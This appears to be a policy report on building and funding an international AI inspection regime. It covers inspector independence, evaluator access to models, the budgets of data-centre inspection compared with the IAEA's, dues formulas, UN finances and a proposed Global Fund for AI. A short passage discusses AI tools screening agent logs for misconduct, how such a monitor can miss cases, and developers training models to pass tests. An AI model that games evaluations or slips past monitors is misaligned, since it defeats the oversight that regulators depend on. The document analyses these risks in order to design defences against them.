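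Such suspicions are sometimes justified. The UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on staff whom governments lent and paid. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq. The body that replaced it put its inspectors on UN contracts. An AI regime could still borrow people from governments, but it should pay their salaries itself and keep them off inspections of their home country and its main rivals.

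Company experience is harder to do without. Leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its website. A ban on former company staff would exclude many of the best candidates. Future jobs are probably a greater danger than past ones, because an inspector who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it. A year's cooling-off period on full pay would add 20% to the salary cost of a five-year term. The regime could reduce this cost by applying the restriction only to jobs at companies the inspector had assessed. New recruits should also sell any shares in AI companies.

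These rules need to exist before anyone is appointed. The White House removed the former Anthropic researcher partly because it disliked the company, according to Transformer. Clear rules on past employment would have made it easier to tell a real conflict of interest from a political grudge.

Contracted evaluators face a different temptation, to play down problems so that they keep a customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the companies or by outside firms they choose. Companies can also limit those firms' access or stop using them. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, an evaluator would no longer risk losing a customer by reporting a problem.

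None of these methods creates many new experts. A regime with 300 technical staff on five-year terms would have to hire 60 a year, more than half the total of just over 100 that the British institute last reported. A shared school could enlarge the pool, especially in countries with no AI developers. It could teach with Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which evaluators in other countries already know. Students could practise on older models and then spend six months at a national institute. Those trained for free could be required to work for a regulator for two years after graduating. If most of them joined AI companies right after that, the school would mainly be training staff for the industry.

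### Computing power and access

Even excellent evaluators need access to a model and enough money to run it for long enough to test it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that Britain's institute warned in July that cheap tests may understate a model's hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the model attempts each one ten times. The test costs $100,000 if each attempt uses $50 of computing, and $1 million if each uses $500. Ten tests at the higher price would use up the American centre's entire $10 million.

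Companies can reduce the cost of evaluations by letting evaluators use their models for free. But a company that supplies the computing power can ration it, and may be able to watch the tests and train later models to pass them. A regime should have its own computing budget and enough secure capacity to run some models itself. Developers will resist handing over the weights of their best models because someone could steal them. Evaluators could test those models on a sealed-off part of the developer's system, with an agreed amount of computing power and a guarantee that the company can't read their tests.

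Evaluators also need versions of models with reduced safeguards or none, because safeguards can hide abilities that an attacker might later unlock. In May the American centre, then called CAISI, reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it such versions. But the agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a finding can give less access next time.

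The EU can legally compel AI developers to provide information and access to their models. On 29 August the AI Office sent developers its first binding requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. An international regime could get similar access by requiring each member to pass such a law and to let the regime's staff take part in the tests.

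Access also has to come early. The British institute warned in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A right to test models just before they go on sale would not cover this period, when a company may already be using a model to help build its successor. The right should begin when a company first lets its staff use a model for real work.

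Secrecy rules limit what international staff can do. The job at the British institute needs a security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in the UK, and the American centre's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Neither would admit a Chinese inspector, and Chinese laboratories would likewise keep Americans out. National institutes would therefore have to run the most sensitive tests. International staff could supply sealed test questions, watch some of the runs through agreed equipment and ask for a random sample to be repeated. This is weaker than direct testing because a government that wanted to protect its companies would still control the test site.

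### AI tools in the inspectors' own work

AI can save inspectors a lot of work. AI pilot projects in Britain have helped officials find and fix more than a thousand possible security flaws in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Inspectors could use similar tools to translate documents, search billing records and read the long logs that AI agents produce.

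Suppose a test produces 1,000 logs and a person needs half an hour to read each one. Reading them all takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. If an AI tool picks out 50 suspicious logs, and staff read those and a random 100 of the rest, the reading takes 75 hours, which is 85% less.

The danger is that the tool will miss misconduct. Suppose ten of the logs show serious misconduct and the tool finds seven. The random sample then has only a 28% chance of including at least one of the other three. If the tool misses all ten, the sample has a 67% chance of including at least one. Human spot checks are therefore better at exposing a tool that fails badly than at catching its occasional mistakes. Inspectors can measure the occasional mistakes by planting logs that contain known misconduct and counting how many the tool misses.

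An inspection tool is more likely to miss a problem if it comes from the same company as the model under inspection, since the two may share training data and tendencies. The company might also see what the inspectors ask, or cut off their access during a dispute. Using a rival's tool avoids some of these problems but could give the rival confidential information. It would be safer to run tools from several developers on the regime's own machines and compare their answers.

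Governments are already becoming dependent on suppliers. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The American centre has a partnership with Scale, a company in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025. The first test from that partnership measures chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Refusing such help would leave inspectors further behind, but a regime should keep at least one capable open model that no supplier can withdraw. It should occasionally carry out an inspection with that model alone, to check that its staff could manage without the others.

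## Estimating what each job would cost

A regime's running costs depend far more on which jobs it takes on than on how well it pays its staff. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates the yearly cost of six jobs. It sorts 20 existing international bodies by function, following Maas and Villalobos, and uses each group's budgets as a guide to what an AI body with the same function would need.

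| Job | Curl's estimate per year | Why AI might differ from the older bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Reports have to come out more often, so experts would need pay |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | Countries may refuse to share decisions, whatever the budget |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | Many developers to check, unless rules cover only the 40 or so richest |
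| Crisis response | $100 million–$1 billion | Each kind of harm needs its own specialists, and some already work elsewhere |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Governments compete with companies for chips and people |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Access to a model is cheaper than vaccines, but internet connections are not |

Together the six jobs would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion a year. For comparison, the UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). Two of the jobs, joint research and sharing benefits, make up about 91% of the total at both ends of the range. A regime that did only the other four would cost between $205 million and $2.05 billion a year.

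The range for joint research looks too high for a modest laboratory. Curl cites an American plan to give researchers computing power and data for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. He also notes that the Allen Institute for AI does advanced research while spending only $30 million a year on computing. A body that studied the risks of existing models, without training its own from scratch, could cost well under $1 billion.

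Curl calls the older budgets "imperfect proxies". Their main weakness is that they record what members agreed to pay, which may be less than the job needed, so estimates based on them may be too low. Mayhew and Kirsten report in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that in 2023 the IAEA needed 11.6% more money just to keep up with inflation, but its members approved an increase of 6.6%.

Some budgets also leave out unpaid work. The climate panel spends about $10 million a year, which doesn't cover its volunteer authors' time. If the 234 people who wrote its 2021 report on physical science each gave a quarter of their working time, and a full year of each person's work was worth $150,000, their work on that report alone was worth almost $9 million a year.

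### What nuclear inspection costs

The IAEA spends most of its money on things other than inspection. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025).

| Part of the 2026 regular budget | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 171.4 | 39% |
| Management and administration | 94.6 | 21% |
| Nuclear techniques for health, farming and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
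| Nuclear power, fuel and science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Managing technical aid | 31.1 | 7% |
| Buildings and major equipment | 6.0 | 1% |

An AI inspectorate is therefore better compared with the €171.4 million (about $200 million) for verification, plus some share of the administration. This is near the middle of Curl's range for enforcing standards. One comparison for political coordination is the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, which plans to spend about 165 million Swiss francs a year in 2026 and 2027, also roughly $200 million.

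The IAEA's spending on verification covers much more than visits. The agency runs a laboratory that analyses nuclear material and dust, buys satellite images, maintains cameras and instruments, and keeps its own secure computer systems. Across the whole agency, salaries and benefits make up 74% of the operating budget and travel only 4%.

The agency also lists €51 million of verification work for 2026 that the regular budget doesn't cover, and hopes that donors will pay for it. That is equal to about 30% of what members agreed to provide. The gap suggests how far a budget can fall below what inspectors think they need, though an agency asking for money has a reason to make its list long.

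Spending per day in the field is more useful for planning than total spending. In 2023 the IAEA spent €161.8 million from its regular budget and €28.4 million from voluntary contributions on verification, according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). The IAEA reported that its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field that year, including travel and rest. Each field day therefore cost about €13,600, or roughly $15,000, including laboratories, analysts and equipment.

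The visits are fairly short. According to the IAEA, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field activities in 2024 at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations, or a little over two per location. If the number of field days was similar to 2023, each activity took just under five inspector-days.

### An inspectorate for data centres

Nobody has run an AI inspectorate, so this budget is illustrative. Suppose teams of four inspectors visit each of 200 data centres 12 times a year and stay for five days each time. That is 200 × 12 × 4 × 5, or 48,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the inspectorate needs 480 inspectors. At $250,000 each for pay, pension and travel, they cost $120 million a year.

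That figure leaves out the cost of everyone who supports them. At the IAEA's $15,000 per field day, the same 48,000 days would cost $720 million, six times as much.

The difference comes mostly from staff who rarely travel. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column in The Korea Times, mentions some 800 IAEA inspectors. If all of them did field work, each would spend fewer than 18 days a year on it, so the number probably includes analysts and technicians. With the same ratio of staff to field days, an AI inspectorate would need about 2,700 people and cost roughly $690 million at $250,000 each. The two results are close partly because both are based on the IAEA's workload.

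An AI inspectorate could probably manage with less support than that. The IAEA has to assess about 190 states, while the largest data centres are in far fewer countries, and some headquarters costs would not grow with the number of visits. But an AI inspectorate would also have to pay for computing, and a hundred model tests a year at $1 million each would add $100 million. A total between $300 million and $700 million is more realistic than $120 million.

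Permanent teams would cost even more, but inspectors would always be present. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, illness and training raise that to about five. Four posts at each of 200 sites would therefore need 4,000 staff and cost $1 billion a year, excluding support. Ansari considers ordinary site inspections feasible today but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

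The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. It counts only the inspectors, without support.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Yearly cost of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 200 | 50 to 2,000 | $30 million–$1.2 billion |
| Presence at each site | 12 visits a year | 4 visits to permanent teams | $40 million–$1 billion |
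| Days per visit | 5 | 2 to 8 | $48–192 million |
| Team size | 4 | 2 to 6 | $60–180 million |
| Field days per inspector | 100 | 120 to 60 | $100–200 million |
| Cost per inspector | $250,000 | $200,000 to $350,000 | $96–168 million |

The number of sites affects the cost most and is the hardest input to estimate. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Two hundred sites would hold all of them only if the average site had about 100,000 chips. If the average were 10,000, there would be about 2,000 sites, and permanent teams at all of them would cost $10 billion a year. The rule's inspection threshold therefore largely determines the budget, so negotiators should estimate the cost before they agree on it.

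Belfield wants inspectors to concentrate on the largest clusters, partly because inspections are contentious. This would keep the cost down, but the regime would need another way to monitor smaller sites, which can also train powerful models.

Belfield also suggests limiting visits to checks of randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. If two inspectors visited each site for three days, four times a year, 200 sites would need only 4,800 inspector-days a year. That would cost $12 million for the inspectors, or $72 million at the IAEA's full cost per field day. But the saving depends on monitoring equipment that is mostly still in research. Without it, a breach that began just after a visit could go unnoticed for three months, and a four-month limit on detection and response allows only about two months for detection.

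Pay has comparatively little effect on the total cost. Doubling the pay of 480 inspectors to $500,000 each would add $120 million, much less than the cost of moving from monthly visits to permanent teams. If higher pay attracted people who could find a violation in three days instead of five, the time saved would offset 40% of the doubled wage bill.

### A certifying body without inspectors

A body that certifies governments instead of visiting data centres would be much cheaper. Suppose it reviews all 193 UN members every four years, or about 48 a year, and each review takes six people 60 working days each, including a visit to the regulator. That adds up to about 17,400 working days a year, which requires 87 assessors working 200 days each, at a cost of $22 million. If the body employs another 87 people to write standards, help weaker regulators and run the office, the total is about $43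 million, slightly below the bottom of Curl's range for enforcing standards.

AI can change a lot in four years, so the body might review the 20 states with the largest AI industries every year, which would raise the total to about $57 million. The body would also want to repeat some of the safety tests that national regulators rely on, and 50 tests at $1 million each would nearly double its costs. The frequency of reviews and the amount of testing affect the total more than the number of member states does, since most members have no frontier developer to supervise.

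But certification shifts most of the cost to national governments. If 20 countries each spent as much as Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, about £66 million a year, they would together spend about £1.3 billion a year. A comparison of the two designs should include those national budgets, although governments might want capable regulators anyway. They would also bear some of the same costs under an international inspectorate, because they would still have to write and enforce domestic law.

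### How this compares with private spending

In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of roughly $650 billion that year, most of it on AI data centres. An inspectorate costing $720 million would take about 0.1% of that sum. Even the top of Curl's combined range, $22 billion, would take 3.4%.

The comparison shows that the world could afford a regime, but not whether governments or companies would pay for it or how large it should be. If chip prices doubled, private spending might rise sharply while the number of sites to inspect stayed the same. Spending could also fall as AI became more dangerous, if better methods let developers train a harmful model with fewer chips.

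A better way to set the budget is to estimate how much damage each additional sum would prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a serious breach that would cause $50 billion of damage unless inspectors caught it. If another $100 million a year raises the chance of catching it from 60% to 70%, it prevents an average of $250 million in damage a year (5% × 10% × $50 billion), so it is worth spending. If the next $100 million raises the chance only from 70% to 73%, it prevents an average of $75 million and isn't worth spending. All of these inputs are guesses, and nobody can estimate the damage from losing control of an AI system with much confidence. But even rough guesses would focus a budget debate on what the money would achieve, which a fixed percentage of private investment can't do.

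### Where money helps and where it doesn't

Scientific assessment is one of the easier jobs to improve with money. Climate scientists describe the unpaid work on their panel's reports as "unsustainable", according to Curl. Paying the UN Panel's 40 members $1,000 a day for 50 days a year would cost only $2 million a year. But more money would not make AI's future much easier to predict or give the experts a right to see company data.

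Money can also buy computing time for tests, training for regulators in poorer countries, and emergency specialists who are ready to travel. Funders can help share the benefits of AI by subsidising access to models or paying to adapt them to local needs. But subsidies don't remove developers' fear that competitors could use such access to train their own models. For joint research, even several governments together may be unable to outbid the largest companies for chips and researchers.

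Enforcement depends most on political consent. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). By mid-September, its inspectors had made only one visit since then, to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June (Shafaq News, *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran*, 2026). Iran blamed the disruption on attacks on its nuclear sites, and a larger inspection budget would not have given inspectors access to those sites.

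Equipment has the same limitation. The IAEA reported that in 2023 Iran let it install cameras in workshops that make centrifuge parts but didn't let it see the recordings. A legal right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but Baker and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found no member had ever done so.

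For AI, secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than wages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates letting international inspectors see a developer's code, even temporarily, as extremely costly. A regime could reduce the risk of leaks by spending more on sealed test rooms and on equipment that reveals only whether a rule was broken. But some risk would remain, and money would not persuade a government to disregard it if that government believed a leak would make it lose the lead in AI.

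Curl similarly argues that political feasibility is probably a larger barrier to enforcement than funding. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already control much of the hardware supply chain, so they can set standards and restrict exports without giving an international agency any power. The argument is strongest for the United States, because the Dutch and Japanese governments might rather have a vote in an agency than follow export rules that the United States largely decides.

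These obstacles affect how quickly an inspectorate should grow. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, but it still studies satellite images, maintains equipment and trains people for a possible return. Its 2026 plan includes about €8 million for this work and for monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, though more than half of that is still unfunded. An AI regime could likewise begin with a small team that designs inspections and practises them at data centres whose owners volunteer. It could hire the other several hundred inspectors once states had signed agreements to let them in.

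## Raising money without giving donors control

The states and companies that an AI regime checks are also those most able to pay for it. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, so a body could lose much of its income in a single dispute with Washington. Curl divides the income of international organisations into assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed formula; voluntary contributions, which donors may restrict or withdraw; and money an organisation earns itself. An AI body could also draw on levies, an endowment or philanthropy.

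| Source | Possible size | Reliability | Independence | Political chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Good if the largest members pay | Good unless one member owes a large share | Fair for a small budget |
| Voluntary contributions | A few million to billions | Poor, since donors can stop at any time | Weak | Good |
| Audit fees | About $9–100 million a year | Good if national laws require the audits | Good if companies can't choose their auditor | Fair |
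| Levy on chips | $500 million a year at $50 a chip | Follows chip sales | Depends on the few states that collect it | Poor without US support |
| Levy on large training runs | $200 million a year at 1% of twenty $1 billion runs | Poor, since it falls when training slows | Weak | Poor |
| Endowment | $500 million a year needs about $12.5 billion | Very good once donors have paid | Very good once donors have paid | Poor |
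| Philanthropy | Usually millions | Poor after the first few years | Depends on where the wealth came from | Good |

A levy of $50 on each advanced chip could raise $500 million a year. This estimate, shown in the table, assumes that manufacturers sell 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, so the levy is less than 0.2% of the price. Production is so concentrated that very few governments would have to collect the money, but those governments could withhold it during a dispute.

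A levy on training runs would give developers another reason to hide their runs or split them into smaller ones. It would also give the regime a financial interest in activity it might need to stop. If members agreed to pause large training runs, the income would disappear just when inspectors had the most to check.

Charging an industry has precedents. A charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health body, according to the UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). That is roughly $130 million a year. But in October 2025 governments put off a vote on a worldwide charge for ships' emissions after the United States threatened its supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. For AI, the UN report proposes a milder, voluntary scheme in which large technology platforms would donate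 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. On $1 trillion of transactions, that would come to $100–500 million. A company could, however, stop donating after a report criticized it.

An endowment would protect independence best, because donors who have already handed over the money can't threaten to withhold it. Governments may dislike it for the same reason. A $1 billion endowment that paid out 4% a year would provide $40 million, nearly enough for a small body that certifies national regulators. To keep that body independent, the endowment's managers would also have to avoid investing in the AI companies those regulators supervise. Ordinary philanthropy is easier to get but doesn't last. According to a white paper described in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years.

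### Splitting a $500 million budget

Assessed contributions need a formula. The UN bases each country's share of its budget mainly on national income, with discounts for poor and heavily indebted countries, a maximum of 22% and a minimum of 0.001%. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22%, China 20%, Britain 4% and Burundi the minimum.

An AI body could instead bill members by their share of the world's AI computing power. The table uses the 2025 estimate of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, and assumes 1% for Britain and none for Burundi. When a cap limits one state's bill, the other states cover the difference in proportion to their computing power.

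| | UN scale | Compute, no cap | Compute, 40% cap | Compute, 22% cap | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110 million | $375 million | $200 million | $110 million | $2.6 million |
| China | $100 million | $75 million | $180 million | $110 million | $2.6 million |
| Britain | $20 million | $5 million | $12 million | $28 million | $2.6 million |
| Burundi | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.6 million |
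| Other 189 UN members | $270 million | $45 million | $108 million | $252 million | $490 million |

A 22% cap cuts the American bill by $265 million. China's share of that shortfall would raise its bill to $234 million, so the cap has to apply to China as well. The other states, with 10% of the computing power, then pay 56% of the budget, and Britain pays more than it would under the UN scale. If nobody covered the shortfall, the body would have only $235 million.

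But a cap also limits the shortfall when a large member doesn't pay. Suppose the body has no reserves, spends the same amount each month, and receives all paying members' dues on 1 January. If the United States pays nothing, the money lasts into October under the UN scale but only until the end of March under the uncapped compute formula. If China doesn't pay either, the money runs out at the end of July under the UN scale.

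Equal shares would make the body least dependent on any one member, but they would drive poor states away. Burundi would pay over 500 times what it owes under the UN scale, and 24 times as much per inhabitant as the United States. The UN scale, or something close to it, is the most practical basis for dues. The body could then also charge the AI industry directly through fees or levies, without making its budget depend on the government that hosts most of the industry.

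Large payers may still want votes in proportion to their money, but under the uncapped compute formula, proportional voting would let the United States decide everything alone. Curl suggests separating votes from dues, as CERN does by giving its members equal votes. Large payers could reasonably object that most members pay very little and could vote for spending that others would have to fund.

A fair compromise would give larger contributors extra influence over the budget only. Passing a budget could require the support of two-thirds of members, who together owe at least two-thirds of the dues. Under the UN scale, the United States and China could block a budget together, but neither could do so alone. The rule would not apply to findings about breaches, so larger contributors would have no extra influence over them.

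### Squeezing the nuclear agency and steering the WHO

The IAEA gets most of its budget from assessed contributions, but a few wealthy members have still been able to restrict it. According to The Korea Times, the Geneva Group, an informal club of large, mostly Western contributors, began in the 1980s to impose a policy of zero real growth on the UN system, under which budgets could rise only with inflation. The policy later became zero nominal growth, which ruled out even increases for inflation. At 3% inflation, ten years of that policy would cut what a budget can buy by 26%.

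Even zero real growth in its budget would strain an AI inspectorate. If the number of large data centres doubled in three years, the money available to inspect each one would halve. A treaty could avoid this by linking the inspection budget to the number of sites that members have agreed to open to inspectors.

The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's dues, and both increasingly pay late. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments came soon. The Korea Times column, co-written by a former chief of staff at the agency, calls the delays "bullying behaviour". They may have other causes, such as domestic budget problems, but they give large members the same leverage. Governments also pay extra for programmes they value, and the column warns that this can give them too much influence over the agency's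 priorities.

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies much more on voluntary money, which Curl reports makes up over 75% of its budget. Donors can direct much of it to particular diseases or projects, so the WHO can struggle to pay for work that its members voted for but no donor favours. Critics also believe the WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 a global emergency because it feared losing Chinese contributions. That is hard to prove, since the WHO also needed China's cooperation to get information about the outbreak.

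WHO members agreed in 2022 to raise their assessed contributions (membership dues) in stages until these covered half of the core budget. The United States left in January 2026, and the organisation lost both its dues and its future donations. Relying more on dues protects an organisation from donors' preferences, but not from the departure of a large member.

Some new work never gets enough money to start properly. In 2024 the UN asked for $8.5 million to begin carrying out the Pact for the Future, which included the plans for the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, and got $2.9 million. Members could easily have afforded the full amount, which was about 0.2% of the UN's regular budget. They had approved a long list of promises without agreeing to pay for the staff to carry them out.

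### The UN's cash shortage

The UN Charter obliges members to pay their dues, but the UN can't force them to. It collected only 76.7% of its assessed contributions in 2025 (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*). It isn't allowed to borrow from banks. In autumn 2025 it borrowed about $607 million from its own reserves and special accounts, starting with $250 million to pay salaries (Navarro, 2026, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*). It began 2026 with no cash reserves (Hindustan Times, *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*).

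A 75-year-old accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit its members for unspent money, even money it had never received. Suppose the UN bills its members for $100 and collects $75. It can spend only $75, so the rule treats the missing $25 as unspent and takes it off a later year's bills. If that year's budget is also $100, members owe only $75, and if they again pay three-quarters, the UN gets about $56. States that hadn't paid received these credits too.

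On 30 June the General Assembly suspended this practice for a four-year trial, so the UN now has to return unspent funds only when it has the cash. Without the change, it would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 12% of this year's regular budget. The UN's controller told reporters that the decision would keep the organization from sinking but was no substitute for full payment, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

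In January, UN officials feared they might have to close the New York headquarters by August and cancel the September meeting of world leaders. The meeting went ahead, and in September the United States paid $827 million, including $725 million for the regular budget. Navarro reports that the United States still owed about $4.2 billion, counting peacekeeping. On 19 October, an Indian delegate put unpaid dues for the regular budget at $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, with one member owing more than 90% of the $1.46 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

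The UN has meanwhile shrunk. It abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January and had abolished 3,116 by October, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*. Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office on 31 December, has proposed a slightly smaller budget of $3.3 billion for 2027.

American officials have argued that the UN was wasteful and needed to shrink. Some of its programmes do overlap, but Navarro, a financial controller, points out that spending cuts don't make members pay. If a state that owes 22% of the dues pays nothing, a budget of any size will be 22% short. In March a Chinese delegate also blamed the largest contributor's arrears, according to the UN's *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session*. China pays in full but often late in the year, which causes a smaller version of the same problem.

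### Testing Curl's five principles

One of Curl's five principles for funding an AI organisation is that dues should reflect what each member gains from belonging. The World Trade Organization bills members by their share of trade, and the International Maritime Organization bills them largely by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. For a shared AI laboratory, Curl suggests counting each country's researchers. By that measure, Italy, with 16.1% of CERN's personnel, would pay more than Germany, with 9.3%, although Germany's economy is larger. Members might then press the laboratory to hire fewer of their citizens, so he also proposes capping dues and hiring on merit.

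Charging the main beneficiaries most works better for a laboratory than for an inspectorate. The states with the most computing power would bear most of the restrictions, so they may not see themselves as the main beneficiaries. Dues based on computing power would also give governments a reason to under-report their data centres, and inspectors need accurate information about those more than anything else. Members would also have to decide who pays when an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf. Shipping dues, for example, fall heavily on countries such as Liberia and Panama, where many foreign owners register their ships.

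Curl also wants leniency for members who can't pay and penalties for those who won't. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, CERN suspended the country's fees without expelling it. The UN, by contrast, takes away a state's General Assembly vote once its arrears reach two years' dues. As of January, Venezuela had lost its vote over arrears of about $38 million, while the United States still had its vote despite owing almost $2.2 billion to the regular budget.

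The two-year limit would let a large member disrupt the body's work by withholding money. In a $500 million AI body that used the UN scale, the United States could withhold up to $220 million before losing its vote, and the body might run out of cash long before then. A limit of six or nine months would be safer, with an exemption for states in a real crisis. Curl suggests that non-payers could also lose access to reports or emergency help. But withholding a warning about a dangerous model would be a mistake, because a resulting accident could harm members who had paid. Barring non-payers from council seats and senior appointments would be better.

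Curl thinks core work should be able to continue if every voluntary contribution stopped. That is sensible but not enough, because assessed contributions can stop too, as the UN's cash shortage shows. A stricter test is whether the body could do its essential work for a year without its largest payer. If contributions followed the UN scale, a body with a $500 million budget would need a reserve of at least $110 million, or a plan for which work to drop.

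For earmarked donations, Curl recommends rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. Each project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could provide more than a set share, and the organisation would decide in advance which restrictions to accept. For example, a donor could ask the WHO to spend its donation on vaccines, but could not ask for vaccines made in the donor's own country. With a 25% limit per donor, a $20 million testing programme would lose at most $5 million if one donor left.

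The limits should apply to the whole budget as well as to each project. Otherwise a government could stay under 25% on every project and still provide nearly a quarter of the organisation's money. Donors can also influence an organisation by paying only for subjects they like. *Financing the United Nations*, a September paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, therefore recommends that the next Secretary-General say which core functions need protection and refuse money with conditions that prevent the UN from carrying out agreed mandates.

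Finally, Curl wants the organisation to earn some of its own money. The International Organization for Standardization gets nearly a third of its revenue from royalties on sales of its standards, and the ITU gets about a fifth from publications and filing fees. If 45 AI companies each paid $200,000 a year for an audit, the fees would raise $9 million, which Curl rounds up to $10 million. The $9 million would cover 1.8% of a $500 million budget, or about a fifth of the budget of a certifying body that spends $43 million a year.

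The fee would pay for only a fifth of a $1 million model test. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million each complying with one financial reporting law. A fee of that size would raise $99 million from the 45 companies. To fund the whole $500 million, each would have to pay about $11 million, which the largest could afford but smaller developers might not. Fees in proportion to a company's computing power would be fairer. A body that relied on a few companies for most of its income might hesitate to shut one down, so members' dues should still pay for the core staff.

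### The Global Fund for AI

The proposed Global Fund for AI would help countries use the technology, not inspect it. A UN advisory body recommended a fund in 2024, and Guterres set out a design in the 2025 UN report. The fund would focus on countries with hardly any AI capacity and help each one acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and usable models, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. The report suggested starting with $1–3 billion to move a group of countries up to basic experimentation in two to four years.

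At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion and called it "less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to Anews, a Turkish news site. That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres: AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026). On 23 November, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal, and no public pledges appear to have followed. Participants at a summit in Barbados that day urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks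 worldwide* (2026).

One objection is that $3 billion is too little to make countries independent. Spread evenly over the 92 states that the UN considers most vulnerable, it comes to about $33 million each. A country that spent a third of its share on chips at $30,000 each could buy about 360, and would still have to pay for a building and electricity. As McNeil argues, these countries would also remain dependent on foreign suppliers. The UN report responds that they could adapt open models instead of building their own, and would at least have people who understood the technology. Their governments would still need suppliers, but could use this expertise to choose them more carefully.

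Another objection is that similar programmes already exist. African leaders announced a $60 billion AI fund in 2025, and the African Development Bank and the UN's development agency are starting the AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). But according to the UN report, several announcements came without a clear source of money, and 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from them.

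Money from a single donor often serves the donor's own industry. The United Arab Emirates is financing a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa through its export office. A year after the launch, the office was already deploying over 10% of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). This is much faster than the UN has managed, but the office exists to help Emirati exporters, and an African ministry might prefer software from another country or a local company.

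The UN's fund would pool its donations, which makes it harder for one donor to promote its own companies. Independent experts would assess the projects, and a committee of donors, UN agencies and recipients would guide decisions. *Financing the AI Triad*, a 2026 white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative comparing nine global funds, also favours review bodies insulated from politics. But all donations would be voluntary, so the largest donors could still get their way by threatening to stop giving.

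Legally binding pledges would reduce that danger. Governments made pledges lasting 10 to 20 years to the vaccine fund Gavi, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The UN report suggests similar bonds for AI, including for data centres. They would suit training and language data better than data centres, because governments could still be paying for chips ten years after the chips became obsolete.

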